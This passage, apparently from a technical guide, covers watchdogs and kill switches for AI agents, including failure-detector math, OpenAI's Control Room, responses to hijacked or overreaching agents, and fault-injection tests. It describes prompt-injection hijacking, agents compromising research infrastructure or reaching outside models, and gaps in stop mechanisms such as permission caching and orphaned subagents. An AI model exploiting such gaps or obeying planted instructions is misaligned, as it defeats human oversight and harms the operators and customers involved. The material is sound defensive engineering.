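OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring takes 20 per cent of the computing it monitors, not of the company's total computing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of the newer Astra model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing this is.

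Continuous monitoring with a 20 per cent overhead would cost $2 an hour for an agent that uses $10 of computing an hour. In the hijacking example, checks every 12 minutes plus the expected damage cost only $1 an hour, so continuous monitoring wouldn't pay for itself. The two would cost the same if the damage were $200,000 an hour instead of $50,000. This comparison favours continuous monitoring because it assumes that the monitor stops a fault immediately. A monitor that reads everything has no interval P, but d and e still apply. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and The Next Web reports that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that window.

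### Measures of a detector's quality

A single accuracy figure is not enough to compare two watchdogs. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000; journal version 2002) proposes three basic measures for a detector that alternates between trusting and suspecting a process.

- Detection time is the time from a crash until the detector begins to suspect the process permanently.
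- Mistake recurrence time is the time from the start of one wrong suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration is how long a wrong suspicion lasts before the detector corrects it.

The last two apply to periods in which the process is healthy, and other measures follow from them. If T_MR is the recurrence time, T_M is the duration and E stands for an average, the mistake rate is 1/E(T_MR). The probability that the detector is right at a random moment is

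P_A = (E(T_MR) − E(T_M)) / E(T_MR)

Detectors with the same probability can make mistakes at different rates. One might repeatedly trust a healthy process for 12 minutes and then suspect it for 4, while another trusts it for 3 and suspects it for 1. Both are right 75 per cent of the time, but the second makes mistakes four times as often.

The mistake rate matters most for a watchdog that kills agents. Suppose a watchdog wrongly suspects a healthy agent 12 times in 30 days, for 10 minutes each time. It is right 99.7 per cent of the time, but it makes a mistake every 60 hours on average. If it kills on every suspicion and the mistakes come at random, a 24-hour run has a 33 per cent chance of a false kill. If it only warns a person, the same mistakes cause 12 unnecessary messages a month. Mistake duration matters for a watchdog that pauses agents, because it determines how much working time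 they lose.

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera also found a flaw in the usual timeout, which restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. A fast heartbeat makes a false alarm about the next one more likely. Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds and the watchdog allows 90 seconds of silence. If one heartbeat arrives immediately and the next takes 35 seconds, the gap is 95 seconds and the watchdog raises a false alarm. If the first had taken 10 seconds, the gap would have been 85 seconds, too short to trigger the alarm.

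Their remedy is to measure from when the agent was due to send each heartbeat. If heartbeats go out every η seconds, the watchdog expects each one within δ seconds of its sending time. It then suspects a crashed agent within η + δ seconds, however slow the network is, which is 90 seconds when η = 60 and δ = 30. For a given heartbeat rate and limit on detection time, no other detector in the large class they analyzed is right more often. The basic version needs synchronized clocks.

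### Thresholds based on the agent's own history

A fixed timeout has to suit both fast and slow periods. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a detector that learns the usual gap between heartbeats and reports a level of suspicion instead of a verdict. It stores recent arrival times, estimates the distribution of the gaps, and computes

φ = −log₁₀ P_later(t)

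where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P_later(t) is the probability that a healthy process would stay silent for longer than t. At φ = 1, a suspicion has about a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. At φ = 2 the chance is 1 per cent, and at φ = 3 it is 0.1 per cent. One program can act at a low threshold and another at a high one, using the same measurements.

φ depends heavily on the assumed distribution. For example, suppose an agent that sends a heartbeat after each step has been silent for 5 minutes. If the gaps between heartbeats follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 seconds, P_later is e^−5, or 0.67 per cent, and φ is 2.2. If they follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 60 seconds and a log-standard deviation of 1, P_later is 5.4 per cent and φ is 1.3. With a threshold of 2, the watchdog would stop the agent after 4.6 minutes of silence under the exponential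 distribution and after 10.2 minutes under the log-normal.

Hayashibara and colleagues use a normal distribution, which makes long gaps look very unlikely. If the watchdog fits one to the exponential gaps in this example, with a mean and standard deviation of 60 seconds, φ reaches 4.5 after 5 minutes of silence. That φ means an estimated chance of about 1 in 32,000, but the true chance is 1 in 148.

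Hayashibara and colleagues had a computer in Switzerland send heartbeats to one in Japan for a week, roughly one every tenth of a second and nearly 6 million in all. Neither machine failed, so every suspected failure was a mistake. The mistake rate fell as the threshold rose to 2, and fell sharply again between 8 and 12. They attribute the second drop to single lost heartbeats no longer triggering suspicions. A threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in 100 million, but the network lost about 0.4 per cent of messages. Some losses came in bursts, the longest lasting about 2 minutes.

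φ describes a single gap, and an agent whose gaps average 60 seconds has 1,440 of them a day. A threshold of 2 would therefore produce about 14 false suspicions daily. To keep the chance of a false suspicion below 1 per cent a day, the watchdog would have to wait through about 12 minutes of silence with the exponential gaps and about 69 minutes with the log-normal ones. These waits differ much more than an operator would expect from the two values of φ.

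Some developers prefer a plain timeout. *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, a proposal in a software project's issue tracker, argues that heartbeat delays aren't normally distributed in general and that most tuning advice amounts to adjusting the acceptable pause. *Failure Detector Configuration*, from the documentation for Hazelcast's distributed data platform, describes both kinds of detector and lists the plain deadline as the default. The Apache Pekko toolkit uses φ, with a heartbeat every second by default, according to its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* page. The φ method suits regular machine heartbeats better than an agent's steps.

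If a watchdog learns from an agent's history, it should keep separate records for model calls, short commands and builds, because a record that mixes 20-second model calls with 40-minute builds describes neither accurately. The harness tracks which kind of operation is in progress, so it can select the record for the watchdog to use. The absolute timeout should not be learned from history, because if an agent slowed down gradually, the watchdog would adapt and accept ever longer gaps.

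### Adding up weak evidence

A rule that requires consecutive failures ignores an agent that alternates between failing and passing. Sequential tests can catch it by accumulating evidence. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each check, the watchdog updates a score:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + ln(p₁/p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of the latest result if the agent is faulty, and p₀ is its probability if the agent is healthy. The watchdog raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long healthy period can't push it so low that a later fault takes longer to detect.

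For instance, healthy agents might fail a check 5 per cent of the time and faulty ones 50 per cent. A failure then adds ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.30, to the score, and a pass subtracts 0.64. If an agent fails, passes, fails, passes and fails, its score goes 2.30, 1.66, 3.96, 3.32, 5.62. With a threshold of h = 5, the watchdog raises an alarm at the fifth check, whereas a rule that requires two failures in a row would never fire on this pattern.

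If the probabilities are right and the checks are independent, healthy agents average at least e^h checks between false alarms, where h is the threshold. That guarantees an average of only 148 checks for h = 5, about a day at 10-minute intervals, but over 22,000 for h = 10. A faulty agent takes about twice as long to reach the higher threshold. The guarantee doesn't hold if false failures tend to repeat, because the checks are then not independent. The calculation for two failures in a row has the same limitation.

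### Slow model replies and long tool calls

The inputs to these formulas can also be wrong because the designer has never seen the agent under load. Metere ran 16 agents on one model server and found that a reply could take minutes to start. In one run, the software's default 120-second idle timeout on streamed replies aborted most of the agents' first turns, even though the agents were healthy. At the peak of a later run, requests waited up to 670 seconds, and the limit is now 900 seconds.

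A 120-second limit may be sensible for one agent with its own server. When 16 agents share a server, a request can spend most of that time in a queue, which is no evidence of whether the waiting agent is healthy. If the server reports when it starts to process a request, the harness can apply one limit to the queue and a shorter one to the reply. Otherwise, the operator should measure waiting times with as many agents as will run in production.

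Long timeouts can miss real hangs, because some hangs last about as long as healthy waits. In one of Metere's runs, an agent ran a text-processing command without naming a file, so the command waited forever for input. Such commands kept two agents alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds after their last reply. A 900-second limit is above the longest healthy wait of 670 seconds, but only 41 seconds below the shorter hang. The type of operation is a better way to tell hangs from healthy waits, because a queued model request might take 15 minutes but a text-processing command on a small file should not.

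Long tool calls, such as the 40-minute build, also need their own time allowances. Requiring two failures instead doesn't work, because the build is still running at the next check and the false failure almost always repeats.

### When the checker is slow

A watchdog measures the time until it processes a reply, so replies that arrived promptly can look late if the watchdog's own machine is overloaded. *Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) describes this problem in software from HashiCorp, which makes server management tools.

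HashiCorp's Consul uses a protocol called SWIM, in which the machines in a group check one another. In each round, a machine sends a message to another and waits for a reply. If none comes, it asks several others to try. If they get no reply either, it tells the group that it suspects the silent machine, which can refute the suspicion before a timeout expires. But if the suspecting machine is overloaded, it may not process the refutation in time, and then it declares a healthy machine dead and tells the rest of the group.

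The team tested this with 100 virtual machines, some of which they overloaded with calculations for five minutes. One overloaded machine caused some false failure reports about healthy machines. When four were overloaded, healthy machines issued hundreds of false reports about other healthy machines.

Lifeguard, their extension of SWIM, has each machine consider whether it is itself the problem. The machine keeps a counter between 0 and 8. The counter goes up by one when a check fails, when the machine has to refute a suspicion about itself, or when a helper doesn't report back as expected. It goes down by one after each successful check. The timeout is then

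base timeout × (counter + 1)

so a base of half a second can stretch to 4.5 seconds. The interval between checks stretches in the same way, from 1 second to 9. The time allowed for refuting a suspicion also starts high and shrinks as other machines independently report the same suspicion. A machine that receives no such reports, perhaps because it is slow itself, waits longer.

With Lifeguard, the group of machines produced no false reports until 16 were overloaded at once, and healthy machines did not falsely report one another until 32 were overloaded. Dadgar and colleagues state that the extensions can reduce false alarms and detect real failures faster at the same time.

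An agent watchdog can use the same idea by recording how late its own checks start and how long a trivial test request takes. If a check due at 10:00 starts at 10:04, the watchdog shouldn't count those four minutes against the agent. Even when extended, the lease must have a latest possible end, because otherwise an attacker who could overload the watchdog would gain time for a hijacked agent.

Starting many checks at the same time can be enough to overload the watchdog. If it supervises 100 agents and runs a one-minute check on each every 10 minutes, spreading the checks evenly keeps about 10 running at any time. If all 100 start at once on a machine that can run only 10 at a time, the last one finishes after 10 minutes, which raises d for that agent from 1 minute to 10.

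### Congestion that fails many agents at once

Calculations for a single agent understate the danger when agents share a model server, a network or a login service. With a false-kill rate of 0.4 per cent a day, an operator of 100 agents might lose one every two or three days. If a shared server causes the false kills, the operator may instead lose none for months and then all 100 in one afternoon, which stops the whole operation even though the average rate is the same.

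Killing agents can also make the congestion worse. Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across many machines, uses checks called liveness probes to decide whether to restart a container. Its documentation similarly warns that badly designed probes can restart containers under high load, which leaves more work for the others and can cause cascading failures. If ten copies of a program each run at 85 per cent of capacity and a probe kills the two slowest, the remaining eight would each need to run at 106 per cent, so they slow down and fail their own probes.

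Restarted agents may add load to a model server by resending their whole history. If a watchdog restarts 16 agents at once and each resends 100,000 tokens, the server receives 1.6 million tokens at about the time it is least able to process them. Spreading the restarts over several minutes reduces the peak.

The supervision system can itself cause many agents to halt at once. In an early run of Enclawed, 16 agents started together and each tried to take control of the same security device. The device's answers got lost, and all 16 agents halted even though the device was genuine. Metere solved this by giving the device a single owner that handles requests in turn.

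Enclawed also avoids expelling agents because of an outage in the coordinators that grant leases. It permanently removes an agent that goes too long without a renewal, but it measures that time in blocks, the batches of decisions that the coordinators agree on about once a second. During an outage, agents still pause when their leases expire, but the coordinators produce no blocks, so the count toward removal stops. Other watchdogs could similarly count only the intervals in which they were able to run checks.

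A watchdog can detect a shared problem by counting how many agents fail at once. If 16 healthy agents each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failing a check, four or more will fail in the same round about once in 900,000 rounds. Four simultaneous failures therefore almost certainly have a common cause. That cause could be a slow shared service, or a planted message that hijacked all four agents. To help distinguish them, the watchdog can send its own test requests to the model server and the other services the agents share. If those requests are slow too, the watchdog can reasonably extend the agents' deadlines for a limited time. If they return normally, the problem is more likely to be in the agents, and the watchdog should keep to its usual limits.

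## What to do when a check fails

When an agent fails its health check, the watchdog can do anything from sending it a message to killing its process. The right response depends on which fault the operator suspects and how much harm that fault could do before anyone can confirm it.

Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty, H the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and K the cost of intervening if it turns out to be healthy. If the response prevents all of the harm, intervening costs (1 − p)·K on average and waiting costs p·H, so intervening is better when

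p > K / (K + H)

Suppose killing a healthy agent destroys $200 of work. If the suspected fault is a loop that would waste $20 before the next review, killing the agent makes sense only when p is above 91 per cent. A pause might cost only $10, which makes it worthwhile above 33 per cent. If the suspected fault is a hijacking that would do $50,000 of damage, killing the agent makes sense above 0.4 per cent. In the earlier example of a good detector, about 9 per cent of hijacking alarms were real, so with these costs the operator should act on every one.

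### From a nudge to a restart

| Response | What it stops | What continues | What the operator loses | Suspected fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge the agent | Nothing directly, but the agent may change course | Everything | A few tokens | Loop, mild drift |
| Ask for a second opinion | Nothing until the verdict arrives | The agent, unless the harness holds back its risky actions | Some computing and time | Unclear evidence of any fault |
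| Pause and keep the state | New steps | Requests already sent and jobs on other machines | Working time | Drift, overreach |
| Withdraw credentials | Use of the services behind them | Model calls, local work and any logins the agent has copied or created elsewhere | Steps that need those services | Overreach, hijacking |
| Cut off model output | New decisions by the model | Programs that are already running | The agent's next steps | Overreach, hijacking |
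| Kill the process | Code on that machine | Remote jobs, subagents elsewhere and scheduled tasks | Unsaved work and any evidence in memory | Hang; hijacking, once the evidence is safe |
| Restart from a checkpoint | The failed attempt | Any cause of the fault that the checkpoint or the task contains | Work since the checkpoint | Crash, hang, stubborn loop |

A nudge suits a likely loop because a few more useless steps do little harm. It works best when it tells the agent to do something specific, like RADAgent's instruction to stop using tools and write a summary. If one or two nudges fail, the watchdog should use a stronger response. Nudging a hijacked agent would be a mistake, because a nudge leaves the agent's access in place and may alert the attacker that the operator has noticed.

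According to the Finnish electronics news site ETN, the security vendor Check Point considers overreach much more common than hijacking and recommends steering an agent that overreaches. A steering system compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without any safeguards. Check Point warns that users may try to get around safeguards that interrupt their work too readily. But it recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because a person can't react fast enough.

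A second opinion is useful when the evidence is unclear. At OpenAI, if a model that reviews agents' work flags something suspicious, an investigative agent examines the case in more detail. The investigator can check the purpose of an evaluation, read transcripts from earlier context windows, and write and run code in an isolated environment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The flagged agent could do a lot of damage during the review, so the harness can hold its irreversible actions until the review is finished and let it continue reading and making local edits.

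The review also needs a deadline and a default outcome, such as OpenAI's rule that teams pause an activity if they can't clear a flag within 30 minutes. If no one answers an overnight alert, a timer outside the agent should pause the activity.

Pausing an agent preserves its history and files, so the run can resume after a false alarm, as OpenAI's trajectory monitor allows. The harness should normally let the current tool call finish and then hold the next one, because freezing a program while it is writing a file can leave the file unusable. During a long pause, logins expire and colleagues may edit the same files, so the agent should reread anything it depends on before continuing.

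An operator that pauses one job can keep expensive hardware busy with others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the share of processors assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. An operator with no other work waiting would leave more of its hardware idle.

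### Cutting access before killing a hijacked agent

If an attacker may control the agent, the operator should first block its network connections and revoke its credentials from outside the agent's machine. A pause command is less reliable because it might have to pass through software on that machine, which the attacker may also control.

Withdrawing credentials may not end access immediately, because many services accept a signed login token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the token has eight hours left, the attacker may have eight hours of access. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem, but a gateway that holds the real credentials and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests is better. The agent never holds a password that could be copied, and closing the gateway cuts off its access to every service behind it.

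The operator can then freeze the machine and copy its memory, disk, agent history and network logs to storage that the agent can't reach. The history should include the exact text that the harness sent to the model, which shows where the planted instructions entered. Asking the agent to summarize what happened wouldn't help, since the attacker's instructions may shape the answer.

Killing the process comes last because it erases anything held only in memory, such as a decrypted file or the address of the attacker's server. A hijacked process should get no warning. Operating systems can give a program time to save its work before it exits, but a hijacked program could use that time to delete logs.

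Sometimes the operator has to cut access for a whole group of agents. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and later restored the service with restrictions, as The Next Web also reports. The shutdown presumably stopped many healthy jobs too, but when shared infrastructure is compromised, the operator may have no safe way to tell which jobs are healthy.

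### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop their model output. It is one of the few published designs for this purpose. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) relays OpenAI's example of how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room, which returns a job identifier.
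2. The code attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before it fulfills a request, the inference engine, which runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If it does, the model generates a response and the engine returns it to the job.
5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system gives Control Room the order, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
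6. The job's code keeps running and may request more output. At the next permission check, Control Room denies the request and the engine refuses it.

Registration also links the job to an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about the job's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

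The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system caches permissions, reusing a recent answer instead of checking again. Without caching, if 10,000 jobs each made two requests a second, Control Room would have to answer 20,000 queries a second. If each job used one engine, and the engine reused each answer for 30 seconds, that would fall to about 333. But an engine that received permission just before the stop order can keep using it until the cached answer expires, so an agent that calls the model every ten seconds might take another three or four steps. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

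OpenAI put the stop control in the inference engines because research code is decentralized and changes often. The engines, Raj explains, have fewer and more uniform code paths. A bug in a researcher's program therefore can't disable the control, as it could if each program had to shut itself down. According to CIOL, a technology news site, one stop order covers every model and engine that a job uses under the same identifier.

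Control Room doesn't shut down the surrounding program. If the agent has already started a script that uploads files, the script can finish without any more model output. Control Room also has no authority over other companies' models, so the script could get output from one of them, as OpenAI's agent did from a public chatbot in September. A stop also doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. An operator who suspects a hijacking should therefore also cut network access and revoke credentials.

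The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. If the September alert had triggered Control Room automatically, the detection delay would have been at most 12 minutes 35 seconds, but if staff had still spent two and a half hours deciding, Control Room would have made almost no difference. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that the system alone would have prevented the earlier incidents. The company has also published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many stops were mistakes.

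In Control Room, a job continues until somebody orders it to stop, so an agent that no monitor flags can keep getting model output indefinitely. A designer could add a lease, under which the central service marks each job as stopped unless a health check renews it every 10 minutes.

### When the checking system breaks

When the checking system breaks, a watchdog that fails closed stops its agents, while one that fails open lets them keep running. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, so if the service goes down, whether from a bug or an attack, the engines deny every request until it returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the company's most advanced models at launch and that OpenAI was extending it to the rest. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system,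 because failing closed can't stop an engine that runs without a permission check.

Amazon Web Services makes the case for failing open in *Implementing health checks*, its guidance for people who run web services. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, stops sending work to a server that fails its check. But if every server fails the check at once, the load balancer fails open and sends requests to all of them, because the problem is probably in the check itself or in something all the servers depend on. Taking every server out of service would turn a possible problem into a complete outage.

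This reasoning depends on what a faulty machine does. A broken web server mostly returns errors, so sending it a request does little harm compared with shutting down the site, but a hijacked agent can do more damage each minute it keeps running.

Suppose a watchdog for 100 agents breaks for one hour, each idle agent costs $10 an hour, and faults occur at the rates used earlier to calculate check intervals. Failing closed stops all 100 agents and costs $1,000. If the agents keep running, on average one starts looping and wastes $10 before the hour ends. There is also a 1 per cent chance of a hijacking, which would cost $50,000 an hour for an average of half an hour, so it adds $250 to the expected cost. Failing open therefore costs $260 on average.

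The answer changes if an attacker can cause the outage. An attacker who controls one agent has a reason to disable the watchdog and could then do $50,000 of damage in the hour. If more than about 1.5 per cent of watchdog outages are deliberate, failing closed costs less on average. The operator may prefer to fail closed even at a lower percentage, because a company can absorb many $1,000 losses more easily than one leaked customer database.

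Failing open suits agents that can do little worse than waste money, such as one that summarizes public documents in an isolated container, while failing closed suits agents that can move money, read private data or change live systems. If a sudden stop would be dangerous, as it might be for an agent controlling a cooling system, failing closed has to mean handing control to a simple fixed program.

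Many agents do both harmless and risky work. When the watchdog breaks, the harness can let such an agent keep reading and editing local files while a gate that fails closed blocks payments, deletions and outgoing data. Slightly longer leases also help with short outages. If the watchdog renews a 15-minute lease every five minutes, the agent has at least 10 minutes left when an outage begins, so a shorter outage doesn't interrupt it. However, a longer lease also lets a fault last longer after renewals stop.

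### Half-finished work

A watchdog can stop an agent at any point in its work. Suppose an agent is paying 50 invoices. For each one, it sends the payment, updates the accounts and emails the supplier. If the watchdog kills it after it sends payment 23 but before it updates the accounts, a restarted agent will find the invoice marked unpaid and may pay it again.

The standard protection is to make each step idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

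f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but adding $500 to a supplier's balance is not. A unique key, such as "invoice-2041-payment", can make a payment idempotent. The payment service stores the key with the result and, if it receives the same key again, returns the earlier result without sending more money.

The harness should create the key from the invoice number, not from the text of the tool call, because a language model may word the payment description differently after a restart. A key based on that text would then change, and the service would treat the repeat as a new payment.

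The harness should also log each outside action before taking it, and log the result afterwards. After a crash, any entry without a result marks an action that may or may not have happened. If that action was a payment, the harness can ask the payment service whether it went through before letting the agent continue. If the harness logged only completed actions, a crash just after the payment would leave no record of the payment.

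A checkpoint is a saved state from which the work can continue. An agent's checkpoint has to include the history, the files, the position in the task and the list of unfinished actions, all from the same moment. If the harness restores yesterday's files with today's history, the agent will act as though today's edits were still in the files.

The square-root formula for the interval between health checks also works for checkpoints, where it balances the time spent saving against the working time lost in a failure. If saving takes 30 seconds and the agent fails once every 50 hours, the best interval is about 55 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then take about 1.8 per cent of running time. The operator should also save before any step that is expensive to repeat.

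Restoring a checkpoint reverses only what the checkpoint contains. It can't bring back money or recall an email, so the operator needs compensating actions, such as a refund or a correction. These should normally run in the reverse order of the original actions. They should also be idempotent, so that the recovery can be rerun safely if it fails halfway. Some actions, such as sending a customer's medical record to an outsider, have no good compensation. They should come at the end of the task and run only after passing a gate.

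### Writes that arrive after the agent has stopped

A request can take effect after the agent that sent it has been killed. Suppose agent A sends a new version of a report to a storage service, but a network fault delays the request. The watchdog kills A and starts agent B, which writes a corrected report. A minute later, A's request arrives and overwrites the corrected report.

A fencing token, a number that increases each time a new agent takes over the work, prevents this. The harness attaches the token to every write, and the storage service rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has seen. If A had token 33 and B has already written with token 34, the service rejects A's late request.

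Until B's first write, the service has not yet received the number 34 and would still accept 33. The watchdog should therefore register the new token with the service before it starts B. The agent must be unable to choose its own token, or a hijacked agent could claim a higher one. If a service can't check tokens itself, a gateway can attach and check them. Some tools already have a similar check. Git, for example, ordinarily rejects an upload if somebody else has added to the branch since the sender last fetched it, although a forced upload can override this.

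Fencing also matters when an operator moves an agent between machines. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. To move an agent, the system stops it and sends its state to the new machine. If the new machine never confirms that the agent has started, the system sends that machine a command to drop the agent, then restarts it on the old machine. If a network fault blocked both the confirmation and the command, two copies could presumably run at once. Fencing tokens would let only one of them change shared data.

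### Subagents left behind

Killing an agent doesn't necessarily stop its subagents, especially if they run on other machines. An orphaned subagent can keep spending money and changing files with nothing left to receive its results.

The harness should record which agent started which, and store the record where the agents can't change it. To shut down a run, the watchdog first blocks the whole run from starting new agents, then uses the record to find and stop every descendant. The block comes first because a parent that is still running may mistake a stopped subagent for a crashed one and replace it. Afterwards, the watchdog should check the record again for any subagent that started just before the block. The search should also cover scheduled tasks and remote jobs.

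A recursive shutdown can miss a subagent that the record doesn't list or that the watchdog can't reach, so each subagent also needs a limited lifespan. Its lease should never end later than its parent's:

child's expiry = min(child's own expiry, parent's expiry)

Without this rule, the delay in stopping agents can grow with each level of subagents. Suppose each agent renews its subagents' 10-minute leases, and the watchdog stops renewing the top agent's. Just before its own lease runs out, the top agent can give its subagent another 10 minutes, and the subagent can do the same for the next level. In a tree with four levels, the last agent could run for 40 minutes, whereas with the rule every agent stops within 10.

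A system like Control Room would stop subagents along with their parent if they all used the parent's job identifier. A subagent that could register its own job would presumably keep running, so the central service should record the new job's parent and stop both jobs.

Keeping a record isn't enough if the subagents belong to another organization. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from shared environments in which no single organization does. A company that has delegated work to a supplier's agent can withdraw the access it granted and refuse further messages, but it can't kill the supplier's process. If the original request included an expiry time, the supplier's system could at least be set to stop then.

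### Restart loops

If the cause of a crash is still present, the restarted agent will crash again. An agent that fails 10 seconds after every immediate restart would restart about 8,600 times a day. If each attempt sent the model 100,000 tokens of history, the agent would use more than 860 million tokens a day.

The usual remedy is back-off, which lengthens the delay after each failure. If the delay starts at one second and doubles each time, up to one hour, the same agent restarts only 34 times in the first day. The delay should go back to one second only after the agent has run properly for a while. Otherwise, an agent that starts successfully and crashes ten minutes later would reset the delay every time.

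In Wactorz, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and then up to an hour after consecutive crashes, but the restarts never stop. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that an outage in a dependency usually ends, and that an agent that was permanently stopped would stay down until somebody noticed. This suits an agent that reads a door sensor, but an agent that spends heavily on each attempt should stop after a fixed number of restarts and alert a person.

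Waiting doesn't fix some faults. When an agent's code fails to compile, Wactorz reports the failure to the user and doesn't restart the agent. If the code repeatedly produces errors while running, Wactorz sends the code and the error message to a language model for repair.

In the Wactorz demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counts people on camera and divides the total by zero once it reaches 10. The division failed three times in four seconds, the model rewrote the code, and the count continued from 10 without a reset. But the repair removed the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues conclude that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". The system saves the repaired code and uses it after later restarts, so a bad repair would persist. A watchdog should therefore run its full health check after an automatic repair, including the comparison with the original task.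 The demonstration was a single run, and Kasnesis and colleagues report no success rates for repairs.

### Restarting a hijacked agent

Restarting from saved state lets an agent keep its progress after a crash, but after a hijacking the saved state may contain the attack. Suppose an agent reads a web page that tells it to copy every new customer record to an outside address. The text enters the agent's history, which the harness saves at the next checkpoint. If the operator kills the agent and restores that checkpoint, the model reads the instructions again and may obey them.

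Deleting the web page from the history may not remove the instruction planted in it. If the harness has since summarized the history, the instruction might now read "remember to copy new customer records to the backup address", with no sign that it came from a stranger. The agent may also have saved it as a rule, put it in a source code comment or passed it to a subagent. The original page or email may still be in the queue. Saved state can also contain attack code, because some file formats run code when a program loads them. When Wactorz moves an agent, it rejects such files sent back from a remote machine and always restarts the agent from the main computer's copy of the agent's program. The agent's other saved data still moves with it, so planted text could too.

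The operator should go back to a checkpoint from before the planted text arrived, which may be much earlier than the alarm. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint every hour, the text arrives 3.5 hours into the run and the alarm comes at 5.2 hours. The checkpoints from hours 4 and 5 are contaminated, and the latest clean one is from hour 3. Operators therefore need to keep some checkpoints for longer than an attack might go unnoticed. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's access to the Australian medical portal, and an operator who kept only the last 24 hourly checkpoints would have had no clean ones left by then.

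If nobody can find the point of entry, the safest course is to start a new agent with the original task, new credentials and no memory of the old run. It can reuse finished work after an independent check, such as a code review. The operator should also block the source of the attack and give the new agent less access than the old one had. The Insider reports that OpenAI had disconnected its most capable models from the internet when it resumed training them on 1 October 2026, after the September incident.

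A restart with the full history can also bring back faults that involve no attacker. A looping agent will see its own repeated steps again, and a drifting one will see hours of work on the wrong subject. In both cases, the harness should restore a checkpoint from before the fault began and add a short note about what went wrong. For a drifting agent, it should also add the original request word for word.

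### Choosing a response

The table gives starting points. If the agent can do serious and irreversible harm, the operator should move to the harder response sooner.

| What the evidence suggests | First response | If that fails or the evidence gets stronger | Restart from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Nudge with a specific instruction | Pause for a second opinion, then kill | A checkpoint from before the loop |
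| Hung tool call | Cancel that call | Kill the process and its children | The latest checkpoint, after checking unfinished actions |
| Crash | Restart with back-off | Stop after a set number of attempts and alert a person | The latest checkpoint |
| Drift | Pause and compare the work with the original request | Discard the work that doesn't serve the task | A checkpoint from before the drift, with the original request |
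| Overreach | Block the action and offer a permitted alternative | Pause, and withdraw the access the agent misused | The paused state after a review, with less access |
| Hijacking | Cut network access and credentials, and stop model output | Freeze, copy the evidence, then kill the agent and its subagents | A checkpoint from before the planted text, or a new agent |
| Unexplained contact among many agents | Cut off the shared server or folder and pause the whole group | Stop every agent in the group and preserve all the logs | New agents, after the operator has closed the channel |
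| Many failures at once, with slow shared services | Extend deadlines briefly and keep gates closed | Pause the agents and restart them gradually | The paused state |
| Broken watchdog, low-stakes agents | Let them run until their absolute timeout | Pause them if the outage lasts | The paused state |
| Broken watchdog, high-stakes agents | Block irreversible actions at once and let the leases expire | Keep the agents paused until the watchdog works again | The paused state, after a fresh health check |

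## Testing whether the watchdog works

If a watchdog raises no alarm for three months, every agent may have been healthy, or the watchdog may be broken. Its records look the same either way. The operator can test whether the watchdog works by causing faults on purpose (fault injection) and recording how it responds.

### Seven tests to run

The tests need a copy of the real system with the same harness, watchdog and settings, but with invented data and logins that don't give access to anything valuable. Six of the tests inject a fault, while the slow-task test runs healthy work that looks like a fault.

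| Test | How to create it | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hang | Replace a tool with one that never returns | The watchdog cancels the call or stops the agent and its child processes |
| Exact loop | Make a tool reply "cache out of date, refresh and retry" every time | The repetition rules flag the agent within a few steps |
| Paraphrased loop | Provide a search tool that finds nothing, whatever the query | A second model or the token rule flags the agent |
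| Slow but honest task | Stretch a build to 40 minutes, or assign a bug that takes hours to find | The agent keeps running |
| Harmless planted instruction | Put text in a web page that tells the agent to request an address the tester owns | An alarm if the agent obeys, and none if it ignores the text |
| Dead checker | Kill the checking program, and in separate trials freeze it | The agents stop or continue, as the operator chose in advance, and a person gets an alert |
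| Lost network link | Block traffic between the watchdog and the agent's machine | The agent stops when its lease runs out |

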